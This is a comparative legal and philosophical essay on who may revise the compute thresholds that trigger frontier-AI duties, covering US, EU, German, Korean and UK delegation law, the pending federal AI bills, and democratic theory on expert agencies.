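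California's leading case is Kugler v. Yocum (1968). A proposed initiative would have required the city of Alhambra to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Opponents said this let Los Angeles legislate for Alhambra. The California Supreme Court disagreed because Alhambra's voters would be making the basic choice, parity with neighbouring employers, and the formula only applied it. The court also asked for a safeguard against abuse and found one in Los Angeles's interest in not overpaying its staff.

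The case suggests that a California agency could adjust a threshold if the legislature first decided what the threshold was for. The case would also help a legislature borrowing a number from elsewhere. If California adopted whatever figure the EU uses in Article 51, the built-in safeguard would be weaker than in Kugler, since European officials have to deal with the effect of their number on European companies but not on an Oakland start-up that sells nothing in Europe.

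New York courts look at whether an agency has made policy that belongs to the legislature. In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking for four reasons. The council had weighed health against business interests and written exemptions, it had drafted the rules with almost no legislative guidance, the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject, and the rules had not required special technical expertise. The office that implements the RAISE Act would have the expertise, but a rule lowering the threshold would contradict a number in the statute. Even if the statute expressly let the office change the threshold, it would be legally safer for the legislature to decide how to weigh safety against cost.

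Illinois has a more specific test, from Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co. (1977). The legislature must identify the people and activities potentially subject to regulation, the harm to prevent, and the general means available to the agency. A clause with a movable threshold could meet the first requirement by naming an outer class, such as everyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^24 operations, and letting the agency decide which members of the class owe the duties.

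### Outside standards and private bodies

The makers of a benchmark may correct or replace it, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that federal agencies can write an outside standard into a regulation, but that they must name the version and the regulation doesn't change when the standard does. To adopt a correction, the agency has to issue a new rule.

Congress has more freedom to delegate revisions. Its definition of a "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately maintained list, and includes future revisions. It also adopted the toy safety standard of ASTM International, a private standards body. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety.

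Such arrangements need a public body with real control. In Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins, it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court took the same approach in Consumers' Research. A private company estimates how much the telephone subsidies will cost, but the FCC can revise the estimate and sets the percentage that carriers pay.

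Congress could therefore use a private benchmark to determine when AI duties apply and let an agency reject any new version. The agency would need staff who can find faulty tasks, because without them the private maintainer would in practice control the benchmark.

### The pending federal bills

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the main federal proposals with a published text and a detailed revision clause. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same indicator as the state laws. Every developer above the compute threshold must provide transparency and incident reports. Developers that also pass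 thresholds for revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months have heavier duties. The lower pair of thresholds is $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion. Any increase would require notice and comment and would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

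An increase-only power is easy to defend constitutionally, since the official can release companies from the law but can't bring new ones under it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". But the Under Secretary must choose the thresholds that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the power doesn't allow. *Congress moves at tech pace* therefore proposes letting the official lower the threshold but not raise it. A power to move the threshold in either direction, down to a fixed floor, would suit the criterion better than either version.

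Raising the threshold could also leave a regulatory gap that states could not fill. The bill bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers of any size for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, a company whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 would leave the federal scheme, and California could not subject it to a new reporting law.

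The drafting also needs some repair. The July print appears to give the compute threshold as "10✖26", with a multiplication sign in place of the exponent, and the revision clause refers to lettered subsections of a definitions section that has numbered paragraphs. The sponsors' summary has 10²⁶, so a court would probably correct both errors, but an agency's power to change a number shouldn't depend on a court doing so.

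The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of tests to private verification organisations that the Under Secretary licenses. To get a licence, an organisation must propose its benchmarks and explain how it will keep them up to date. It loses the licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. The largest developers must hire one of these organisations. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but only the Secretary can suspend the model. A public official therefore makes the binding decision, as the coal and telephone cases require.

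The Secretary could issue a provisional suspension for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger were too urgent to allow it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding, and a court could set it aside if it found the order arbitrary. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, a suspension would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so it would cover distilled models that a compute count might miss. But the power itself applies only to frontier models, so every increase in the threshold would exempt more models.

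Under Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington before a model could be suspended, and no other agency could suspend it, as CNA reported. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension order would take effect at once and the developer would have to challenge it afterwards. Evaluators under the AEGIS Act would register with the department but could certify themselves, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

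Bullock describes the draft's rulemaking provisions as almost nonexistent, so the draft apparently leaves any change to its 10^25 threshold mainly to Congress. The policy paper behind it, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), says the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

The third proposal is a Senate draft by Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Semafor reported on 10 September that laboratories and advocacy groups were commenting on the unreleased text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a debate over letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block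 unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty to take reasonable steps can adapt to new technology without anyone revising a number, but the senators would still have to say which developers owe it.

An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would avoid the delegation problem by having Congress make every change. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes compulsory government testing, run by the Department of Energy, for models above a compute threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. That process would be about as slow as passing an ordinary statute. Congress could not speed it up by letting one chamber veto an agency's revision, because INS v. Chadha (1983) requires both chambers to act and the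 President to have a chance to sign or veto.

| Proposal | Compute threshold | Who could change it | Who could stop a model | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | Secretary of Commerce, by order | In House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | 10^25 | Apparently Congress | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
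| Senate leadership draft | Unpublished | Unpublished | The federal government, by a method not yet public | Text unreleased in September 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal | The Department of Energy's testing programme controls entry to the market | Not enacted |

All of these proposals have little time left. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the FRONTIER Act could be part of a package eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI package (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. Baker Botts still described the draft as early and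 private on 5 November.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they will control the committees. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and likely next chair, has her own framework, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. If Congress made those standards binding and let the institute decide which systems they cover, it would delegate far more power than the FRONTIER Act does and would need to give correspondingly more guidance.

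## Delegating the power to revise in the EU and other parliamentary systems

In the United States, the validity of a delegation usually depends on how much guidance the legislature gives. EU law also reserves some decisions for the legislature, however clear its guidance is. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements". The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power.

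Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission revise the threshold of 10^25 operations and defines most of the terms of that delegation. The Commission may amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, but only for classifying models with systemic risk. Article 97 limits the delegation to renewable terms of five years. It is harder to say whether a number that determines who is regulated is a non-essential element of the Act.

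### Is the threshold an essential element?

The leading case is Parliament v Council (C-355/10), which the Court of Justice decided in 2012. The Council had adopted rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU border agency, under its power to supplement the EU's border code. The rules let border guards stop, board and search ships, and hand the people on board to a country outside the EU. The Court annulled the rules because they required political choices between conflicting interests, and because they interfered with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. It also held that the legislature cannot settle what is essential just by delegating it, and that judges decide this from objective factors, including the nature of the field.

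Moving the 10^25 threshold also involves a political choice, because it weighs safety against cost and determines which companies owe the heavier duties. But Parliament and the Council made most of that choice themselves. They defined high impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, wrote the duties, and made the threshold a presumption that developers can rebut. A duty to test a model interferes with rights much less than detention at sea does. The Court would probably accept a change to 10^26 as non-essential.

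Larger changes would be easier to challenge. A threshold of 10^23 would extend the presumption of systemic risk to hundreds of models that are far from the most advanced, which contradicts the Act's definition. A threshold of 10^28 would be about ten times the figure David Sacks gave for the leading models, so the presumption might not apply to any model.

The wording of Article 51(3) also causes a problem because it refers to "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but only paragraph 2 contains a number. Paragraph 1 sets out the general conditions for classifying a model. If the Commission used the power to rewrite those conditions, it would change the category itself, which looks like an essential element of the Act.

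The verb used to delegate a power also limits what the Commission can do with it. In Parliament v Commission (C-286/14), decided in 2016, the Commission had a power to "supplement" a regulation on transport funding and used it to insert new text into that regulation. The Court annulled the measure because a power to supplement only allows the Commission to add detail in a separate act, without altering the law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can therefore replace the number 10^25, but it can only add benchmarks alongside the existing text. It probably couldn't replace the compute presumption with a test score.

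A court can also annul a delegated act because it measures the wrong thing. The Commission adopted an energy label for vacuum cleaners based on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, objected that some machines perform worse as they fill up. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the label, because the underlying law required it to show energy consumption during use, and the Court of Justice had already treated that requirement as essential. A developer could use the same argument against a new compute threshold that didn't track high impact capabilities, but not against the existing threshold, which is in the Act itself, so the Commission runs a greater legal risk by revising an outdated proxy than by leaving it alone.

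### From a draft to a binding number

The Commission drafts the act and must consult experts named by each member state, but those experts cannot block it. It normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. Once it adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.

Parliament or the Council can then stop the delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, so absent members in effect help the Commission. The Council needs a reinforced qualified majority, at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Neither can amend the act. If both say early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner.

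Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, although any changes the Commission has already made to a threshold would stay in force. The current term began on 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the term ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this by about the start of May 2029.

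Article 97 sets the length of only one stage, scrutiny by Parliament and the Council. The other figures in this table are estimates based on how the Commission usually works.

| Stage | Months if quick | Months if slow |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence and write a draft | 3 | 6 |
| Consult national experts and the public; agree the text within the Commission | 2 | 3 |
| Translate and adopt | 1 | 2 |
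| Scrutiny by Parliament and the Council | 3 | 6 |
| Publish and enter into force | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 18 |

If work began in January 2027, the new threshold would take effect between about November 2027 and July 2028. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would be three to eight times larger by then. This process is faster than many American rulemakings but too slow for an emergency. Some EU laws have an urgency procedure, under which a delegated act applies at once and lapses if Parliament or the Council objects. Article 97 has no such procedure, so the Commission would have to respond to a sudden danger by designating individual models.

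### What the Commission has done with the power

The Commission has not used its power under Article 51(3) to amend the threshold. No delegated act or published draft is known as of December 2026, although requests for one go back well over a year.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and wanted to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

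The work then seems to have lost priority. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, described an internal document that lowered the priority of several pieces of secondary legislation for 2026, including the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. Those criteria may be the ones in Annex XIII, the 10^25 threshold or both. By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

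In the EU, normally only the Commission can propose a law, so Parliament and the Council can't amend Article 51 of the AI Act whenever they think it is outdated. But once the Commission had proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, they could have tried to add a new threshold during the negotiations. The final text, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 51 unchanged.

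The amending act changes Article 97 only to add two new powers to the list. The new powers run for five years from July 2026. The power over the compute threshold keeps its original starting date and is still covered by the rules on renewal, revocation and objection. Parliament and the Council thus confirmed the Commission's power two years after granting it and gave no instruction on how to use it.

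Parliament and the Council apparently trusted the Commission to change a number, but elsewhere in the same law they did not let it decide when a whole set of duties would begin. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that companies need for the rules on high-risk AI systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission therefore proposed that these rules should start to apply some months after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

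Calls for a revision continued after the Omnibus. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects hundreds of models to exceed 10^25 in the next few years, an estimate that Kumar and Manning's forecast makes plausible. He told an interviewer that nobody knows how the AI Office will supervise them and that the Commission has to re-examine a standard set three years ago, according to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

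Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thinks the Act can keep pace with developments because its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle and the Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. This is a fair answer to the worry that the Act will miss dangerous models, since the panel can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold. It doesn't help a developer whose unremarkable model is above the threshold and who has to argue that it should be exempt.

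The AI Office has at least been collecting evidence that a revision would need. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Nothing suggests that the review was a first step towards a delegated act.

The Commission has defensible reasons to wait before changing the threshold. France and Germany want it raised, while the falling cost of dangerous capabilities supports lowering it. The Commission can also adjust the effect of the existing threshold through its counting guidelines, rebuttals and designations. But companies planning a training run now have to guess whether the threshold will still be 10^25 FLOP when the model is finished.

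### Could anyone force the Commission to act?

The Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary". This is stronger than the usual wording, "is empowered", which the Omnibus uses, for example, to let the Commission decide whether to update a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. It is weaker than another clause in the same law, under which the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts on overlapping product rules by 2 August 2027.

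If an EU institution fails to act when the law requires it to, a member state or another institution can take it to court under Article 265 of the Treaty. The claimant must first call on the institution to act and give it two months to respond. Sweden won such a case in 2015. A law on biocides, chemicals that kill pests and germs, had required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting substances by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date and argued that it needed to assess the economic impact first. The General Court held that the duty was clear, precise and unconditional, and that the Commission had broken it.

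A case over the compute threshold would be much harder to win. Because there is no deadline, the claimant would have to prove that a change had become necessary, and the Commission could reply that rebuttals and designations already correct the errors. On complex technical questions, EU judges usually intervene only if the Commission has made a manifest error. The claimant would also have to show that "state of the art" requires a change in one direction, although the Act supports arguments for either direction.

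The words "shall adopt" still have some force. If the Commission conceded that the threshold no longer reflected the state of the art and did nothing for years, a government would have a serious case. Even then, the court could only find that the Commission had failed to act, and would not set the threshold itself. After Sweden won its case, the Commission took until September 2017 to adopt the criteria for biocides. Developers would find it harder to bring such a case, since a private claimant generally needs to show that the missing act would concern it directly and individually.

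### Handing the choice to an agency

A legislature that found the Commission too slow or too political might want a specialist agency to set the threshold. EU law has restricted this since Meroni v High Authority (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that kept down the price of imported scrap metal. The bodies calculated the levies that steel companies had to pay, and Meroni, an Italian company, challenged its bill. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it supervises their use, but not a discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body the Treaty had not given it to.

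The Court relaxed this somewhat in United Kingdom v Parliament and Council (C-270/12), decided in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had let its securities regulator, ESMA, ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). Britain argued that ESMA had too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because ESMA could use it only when a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies, weigh specified factors and review each ban at least every three months. The Court added that Article 290 does not prevent the legislature from giving binding powers to an agency.

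An agency could therefore decide that a model meets detailed criteria, or calculate a threshold from a formula in the Act. A power to choose whatever threshold best balanced safety and innovation would be harder to defend, since that is the kind of policy choice Meroni forbids. EU financial law avoids the problem by having ESMA draft technical standards, which bind companies only once the Commission has adopted them. The AI Office doesn't raise the issue because it is part of the Commission, and the scientific panel doesn't because it only advises.

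### The Kalkar decision

A legislature can avoid having to revise a number by writing a general standard into the law instead. Germany's Atomic Energy Act, for example, allowed officials to license a nuclear plant only if the builder had taken the precautions against damage necessary "according to the state of science and technology". The required level of safety rose as knowledge improved, without a new statute.

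A farmer challenged the construction permit for a fast breeder reactor near his land at Kalkar, in West Germany. Fast breeders, which produce more fissile material than they consume, were new enough that nobody fully understood their risks. The administrative court in Münster thought parliament itself should have decided whether to allow them, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. In August 1978 that court upheld the statute under which the permit had been issued.

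The court began from the rule that parliament must decide essential matters itself, especially when they affect fundamental rights. Whether Germany should use nuclear power at all was such a matter, because of its consequences for citizens and society. But parliament had decided that question by passing the Act, and it did not have to approve each type of reactor or list every precaution.

The court then compared three technical standards that a statute can refer to. The first is the generally recognised rules of technology. Authorities can identify these easily by asking what most practitioners do, but the rules lag behind new developments. The second is the state of technology, which is more current but forces officials to take part in disputes between engineers. The third is the state of science and technology, which requires a plant to have whatever protection is necessary according to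 the latest science. If engineers can't yet build that protection, the plant gets no licence.

The strictest standard is also the vaguest, and the court thought this was an advantage. It reasoned that fixing the safety requirements in a rigid rule would hold back technical progress and the protection of fundamental rights, whereas an open standard lets that protection improve along with knowledge. The court called this dynamic protection of fundamental rights and accepted that it would make the law less certain. It also said that parliament may have to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments undermine the basis for it.

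The Kalkar reasoning is the best constitutional argument for a movable AI trigger, because it treats flexibility as something the state may owe its citizens. Article 51(1) resembles the German nuclear clause, since it classifies models by high impact capabilities and leaves the methods of assessment open. But the argument mainly supports making rules stricter, as the nuclear standard could become when scientists discovered new dangers. Raising the compute threshold would release developers from duties, and the Kalkar reasoning would support that only if officials had evidence that the models no longer covered were safe.

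The German standard also suited licensing, in which an authority examines one plant for years before it starts operating. An AI developer needs to know before a training run whether it will owe any duties, and it can't work that out from "the state of science and technology". The EU's mix of an open standard and a numerical presumption meets this need better, provided that the Commission keeps the number current.

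### Ministers and decrees

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold entirely to a presidential decree. Under Article 75 of the country's constitution, a statute may delegate to a decree only within a specifically defined scope. The Constitutional Court asks whether a reader of the statute could predict the general content of the decree, and it requires less predictability for technical subjects that change quickly. A reader of the AI Basic Act could predict that the decree would use training compute, but not whether it would set the threshold at 10^24 or 10^26 operations. The delegation is probably constitutional, although the Act gives much less direction than Article 51 of the EU AI Act.

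To amend the decree, the responsible ministry normally publishes a draft for at least 40 days. The government's legislation ministry reviews it, the cabinet discusses it and the President signs it. A determined government could do this in a few months. If the final decree kept the draft decree's reference to a public notice, the responsible minister could change who is covered without going back to the cabinet.

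South Korea's National Assembly cannot veto a decree. The ministry must send it the text, and a committee can report that the decree departs from the statute. If the full Assembly agrees, the government must respond, but it may refuse to change the decree if it gives reasons. In 2015 the Assembly passed a bill that would have let it demand changes to decrees, but President Park Geun-hye vetoed it. The Assembly can still write a number into the Act, but the President can veto that too, and an override takes two-thirds of the votes cast. A company can also ask a court to disregard a decree that goes beyond the statute.

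Britain has no compute trigger, but its ministers often change numbers in Acts of Parliament by regulation, using provisions known as Henry VIII clauses. One example already involves AI. The Enterprise Act 2002 let the government review a merger if the target company had a British turnover above £70 million. In 2018 ministers used a power in the Act to lower this to £1 million, without a new Act, for companies in military and dual-use goods, computer hardware and quantum technology. In 2020 they added artificial intelligence.

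Parliament checks such regulations in one of two ways. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve a draft before it becomes law. Under the negative procedure, the regulation takes effect unless either House votes against it, normally within 40 days. The affirmative procedure formally gives Parliament more control, but Parliament can almost never amend the text under either procedure. The House of Commons last rejected a regulation in 1979.

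Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, ministers set the thresholds that decide which websites owe the heaviest duties. They do so by regulation, after research and advice from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The 2025 regulations cover sites with more than 34 million monthly British users that recommend content to them, or more than 7 million if users can also share posts. Some members of Parliament wanted to include small sites that host dangerous material, but they could only accept or reject the whole draft, and rejecting it would have left the large sites without these duties too. The charity behind Wikipedia challenged the regulations in court because the thresholds could cover a low-risk encyclopedia. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025 but warned that ministers might have to change the regulations if the duties made it impossible for Wikipedia to operate.

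British judges can annul a regulation that exceeds the power behind it, though they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and they read Henry VIII clauses narrowly. In 2016 the Supreme Court stopped a plan to deny civil legal aid to most people who had not lived lawfully in the country for a year. The court held that the minister's power to change which legal services the scheme covered did not let him exclude a group of people for reasons unrelated to the services or to their need for them. If a British AI law allowed ministers to "update technical definitions", using that power to cover new developers could face the same objection. An express power to change the compute threshold would avoid this.

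## What could justify letting an agency change who is bound

Suppose a legislature requires safety reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and lets an agency change the number. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Two years later the agency lowers the threshold to 10^25, and the company has to file reports or pay a fine. The company now has this duty because of a decision by an unelected official rather than by elected legislators.

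A court might well uphold the change. That would show that the official had the power to make it, but not why the company, or anyone else, should accept an official's judgement in place of an elected legislature's. David Arkush describes a traditional explanation, the rule of law ideal, in which the legislature makes the political trade-offs in advance and the agency follows the resulting law. That explanation doesn't cover an official who picks a new number, because picking it means weighing safety against cost again.

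### Citizens set the aims, experts find the means

In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012) proposes a division of labour because working out good policy takes full-time work and most citizens have other jobs. Citizens choose society's basic aims, meaning the things they value for their own sake and how much of one they would give up for another. They do this by electing representatives who stand for different packages of aims. Legislators bargain over these packages, and officials and experts work out how to achieve the agreed aims.

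Christiano draws the line there because people learn about their own values and interests from everyday life, but not about how fast training methods improve. Christiano (2019) adds, in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, that there is no uncontroversial way to say who is an expert on what a society should want.

On this view, the company has no complaint if the legislature decided which danger to control and at what cost, and the agency found that models now reach that danger at 10^25 operations. The agency would be carrying out the legislature's decision under new conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that California's governor commissioned, similarly recommends that lawmakers state the desired outcome clearly and then provide a way to update the threshold, or even replace the metric.

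Christiano's argument depends on a law's aims being definite enough to guide policy. The aims of the EU's Article 51 and California's SB 53 are not definite enough, since neither provision settles whether the threshold should follow a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models. An agency that revised either threshold would have to choose between those aims itself.

The officials also have to pursue the chosen aims faithfully, which Christiano calls "a very big if". Legislators can partly check whether they do through a chain of people with overlapping knowledge. A specialist in AI evaluation can explain a result to an agency analyst who knows some machine learning, and the analyst can explain it to a legislator's aide. Detail gets lost, but the wider community of experts still filters out claims with little support. For compute thresholds, experts would probably reject a claim that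 training efficiency has stopped improving, but a legislator relying on this process would not learn whether the yearly gain is twofold or fivefold.

Viktor Ivanković, in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, examines a further difficulty, that experts can affect a choice by how they arrange the options. An agency that asks a committee to choose between 10^26 and 10^27 has already ruled out 10^25. Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* objects more broadly to schemes that bypass citizens to get better decisions, because citizens must then defer to a judgement they can't control. Christiano can reply that citizens in his scheme still judge the results and bring up problems the experts have missed.

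### Settling the aims inside the agency

Henry Richardson doubts that anyone can separate aims from means so neatly. Statutes state aims vaguely, and people often find out what they want only when they see what they would have to give up for it. A legislature that votes to prevent catastrophic harm has probably not considered how many harmless developers it would burden to catch one dangerous model, but whoever sets the threshold has to.

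Richardson (2003), in *Democratic Autonomy*, accepts that officials will reason about which goals to pursue and asks how they can do so without dominating people. By domination he means the illegitimate use of a power to change other people's rights and duties. Revising a threshold uses such a power. His answer is public reasoning, in which officials have to explain what they are trying to achieve, listen to those affected and be open to changing the plan.

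Blake Emerson (2015) shows that the American Progressive thinkers who first argued for administrative agencies expected them to resolve important value questions in consultation with the affected public. He argues that courts should defer to an agency even on a major question if it has addressed the political and economic issues through a process such as notice and comment.

A consultation on counting floating-point operations (FLOP) will attract AI companies, their lawyers and a few research groups. People who might be harmed by an engineered virus have just as much at stake, but most will never hear of the consultation. An agency can address this imbalance by asking a panel of ordinary citizens how many needless reports they would accept to avoid missing one dangerous model, a question they can answer without understanding FLOP.

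### A right to object or an election

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as not being exposed to another's arbitrary power. On this view, officials can be justified in making decisions that citizens took no part in, provided that citizens can contest them effectively. Citizens need to know the reasons, have a way to object and get a hearing before someone who can change the outcome. The EU's rebuttal procedure gives a developer some of this, but only the developer can use it, and the Commission hears objections to its own presumption.

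Pettit has also defended taking some decisions, such as where to draw electoral districts, away from elected politicians because those politicians have too much at stake. A legislator with a large AI company in the district may have a similar conflict of interest over a compute threshold.

In *Prodelegation* (1985), Jerry Mashaw argued that broad delegation can make American government more responsive to voters. The whole country votes for a President, whose appointees can change an agency's course within existing law, while amending a statute takes both chambers of Congress. If voters elect a President who promised stricter rules on AI, an agency with the power to change the threshold can tighten the rules fairly soon. A threshold fixed by statute would continue to reflect the preferences of an earlier electorate until Congress amended it.

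Few people will choose either a President or a member of Congress for their views on a compute threshold of 10^25, so this objection counts against most technical legislation. A more serious difficulty for Mashaw is that a President elected mainly because of the economy may treat the victory as approval for every decision his agencies make. Pettit's right to contest those decisions would still matter in that case.

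### Legislators who would rather not vote

Theodore Lowi argued in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that vague delegation replaces law with bargaining. Congress announces a goal, and organised interests then negotiate with the agency over what the goal means. David Schoenbrod explained in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that legislators like this arrangement because they can take credit for a popular goal and blame the agency for the burdens of achieving it.

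Schoenbrod spent years in court trying to get lead out of gasoline. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health from air pollution but left the fight over lead to the agency. Most of the lead stayed in gasoline until the mid-1980s. Schoenbrod believes Congress would have acted sooner if its members had had to vote on lead themselves. If an agency could change an AI threshold, a legislator could vote for "safe AI", privately ask the agency to exempt a company in their district, and publicly criticise the agency whatever it did.

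Mashaw replies that legislators also cast a vote when they delegate, so an opponent can campaign against one who gave an agency too much power, just as against one who voted for the wrong threshold. That is true, but voters will find it hard to connect a form they have to fill in today with a vote six years ago.

A better reply is that policy can drift even when the law stays the same. If a legislature sets the threshold at 10^26 and leaves it there for five years, better training methods will let increasingly capable models fall outside the law. No legislator votes for that change in policy or has to defend it. Schoenbrod's concern for responsibility is therefore a reason to hold regular votes on the threshold rather than leave an old number in place. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would partly address this concern by putting each new definition to a vote in Congress, but an outdated threshold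 would stay in force whenever Congress failed to agree.

### Two officials who agree on the science

All of these arguments presuppose that experts can supply the facts. Philosophers of science have questioned this since the 1950s, when Richard Rudner argued that nobody can say how much evidence is enough without considering how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas developed the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), where inductive risk means the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim.

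One of her cases is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers, and others re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990. The tumour counts differed because some slides were borderline. Someone more worried about missing a carcinogen has a reason to count a borderline slide as a tumour. An evaluator deciding whether a chatbot's half-correct answer about a pathogen counts as "help" faces much the same choice.

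We can calculate the effect on a threshold. Suppose two officials, Kim and Lopez, agree that the odds of a model being dangerous equal its training compute divided by 10^27. The odds are then even at 10^27 operations, 1 to 10 (a probability of about 9%) at 10^26, and 1 to 100 (about 1%) at 10^25. These odds are invented, since nobody has a reliable curve relating compute to danger.

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the harm from missing a dangerous model and B the cost of burdening a harmless one. An official should cover a model when the expected harm of leaving it out is larger than the expected cost of a needless burden:

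p × M > (1 − p) × B

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M turns this into a condition on the odds, p / (1 − p) > B / M. Because the odds equal compute divided by 10^27, the threshold is

C* = 10^27 × B / M

Kim and Lopez agree on the odds that a model is dangerous. Kim thinks missing a dangerous model is 10 times as bad as burdening a harmless one and sets the threshold at 10^26, while Lopez thinks it is 100 times as bad and sets it at 10^25. More research on the odds would not settle their disagreement.

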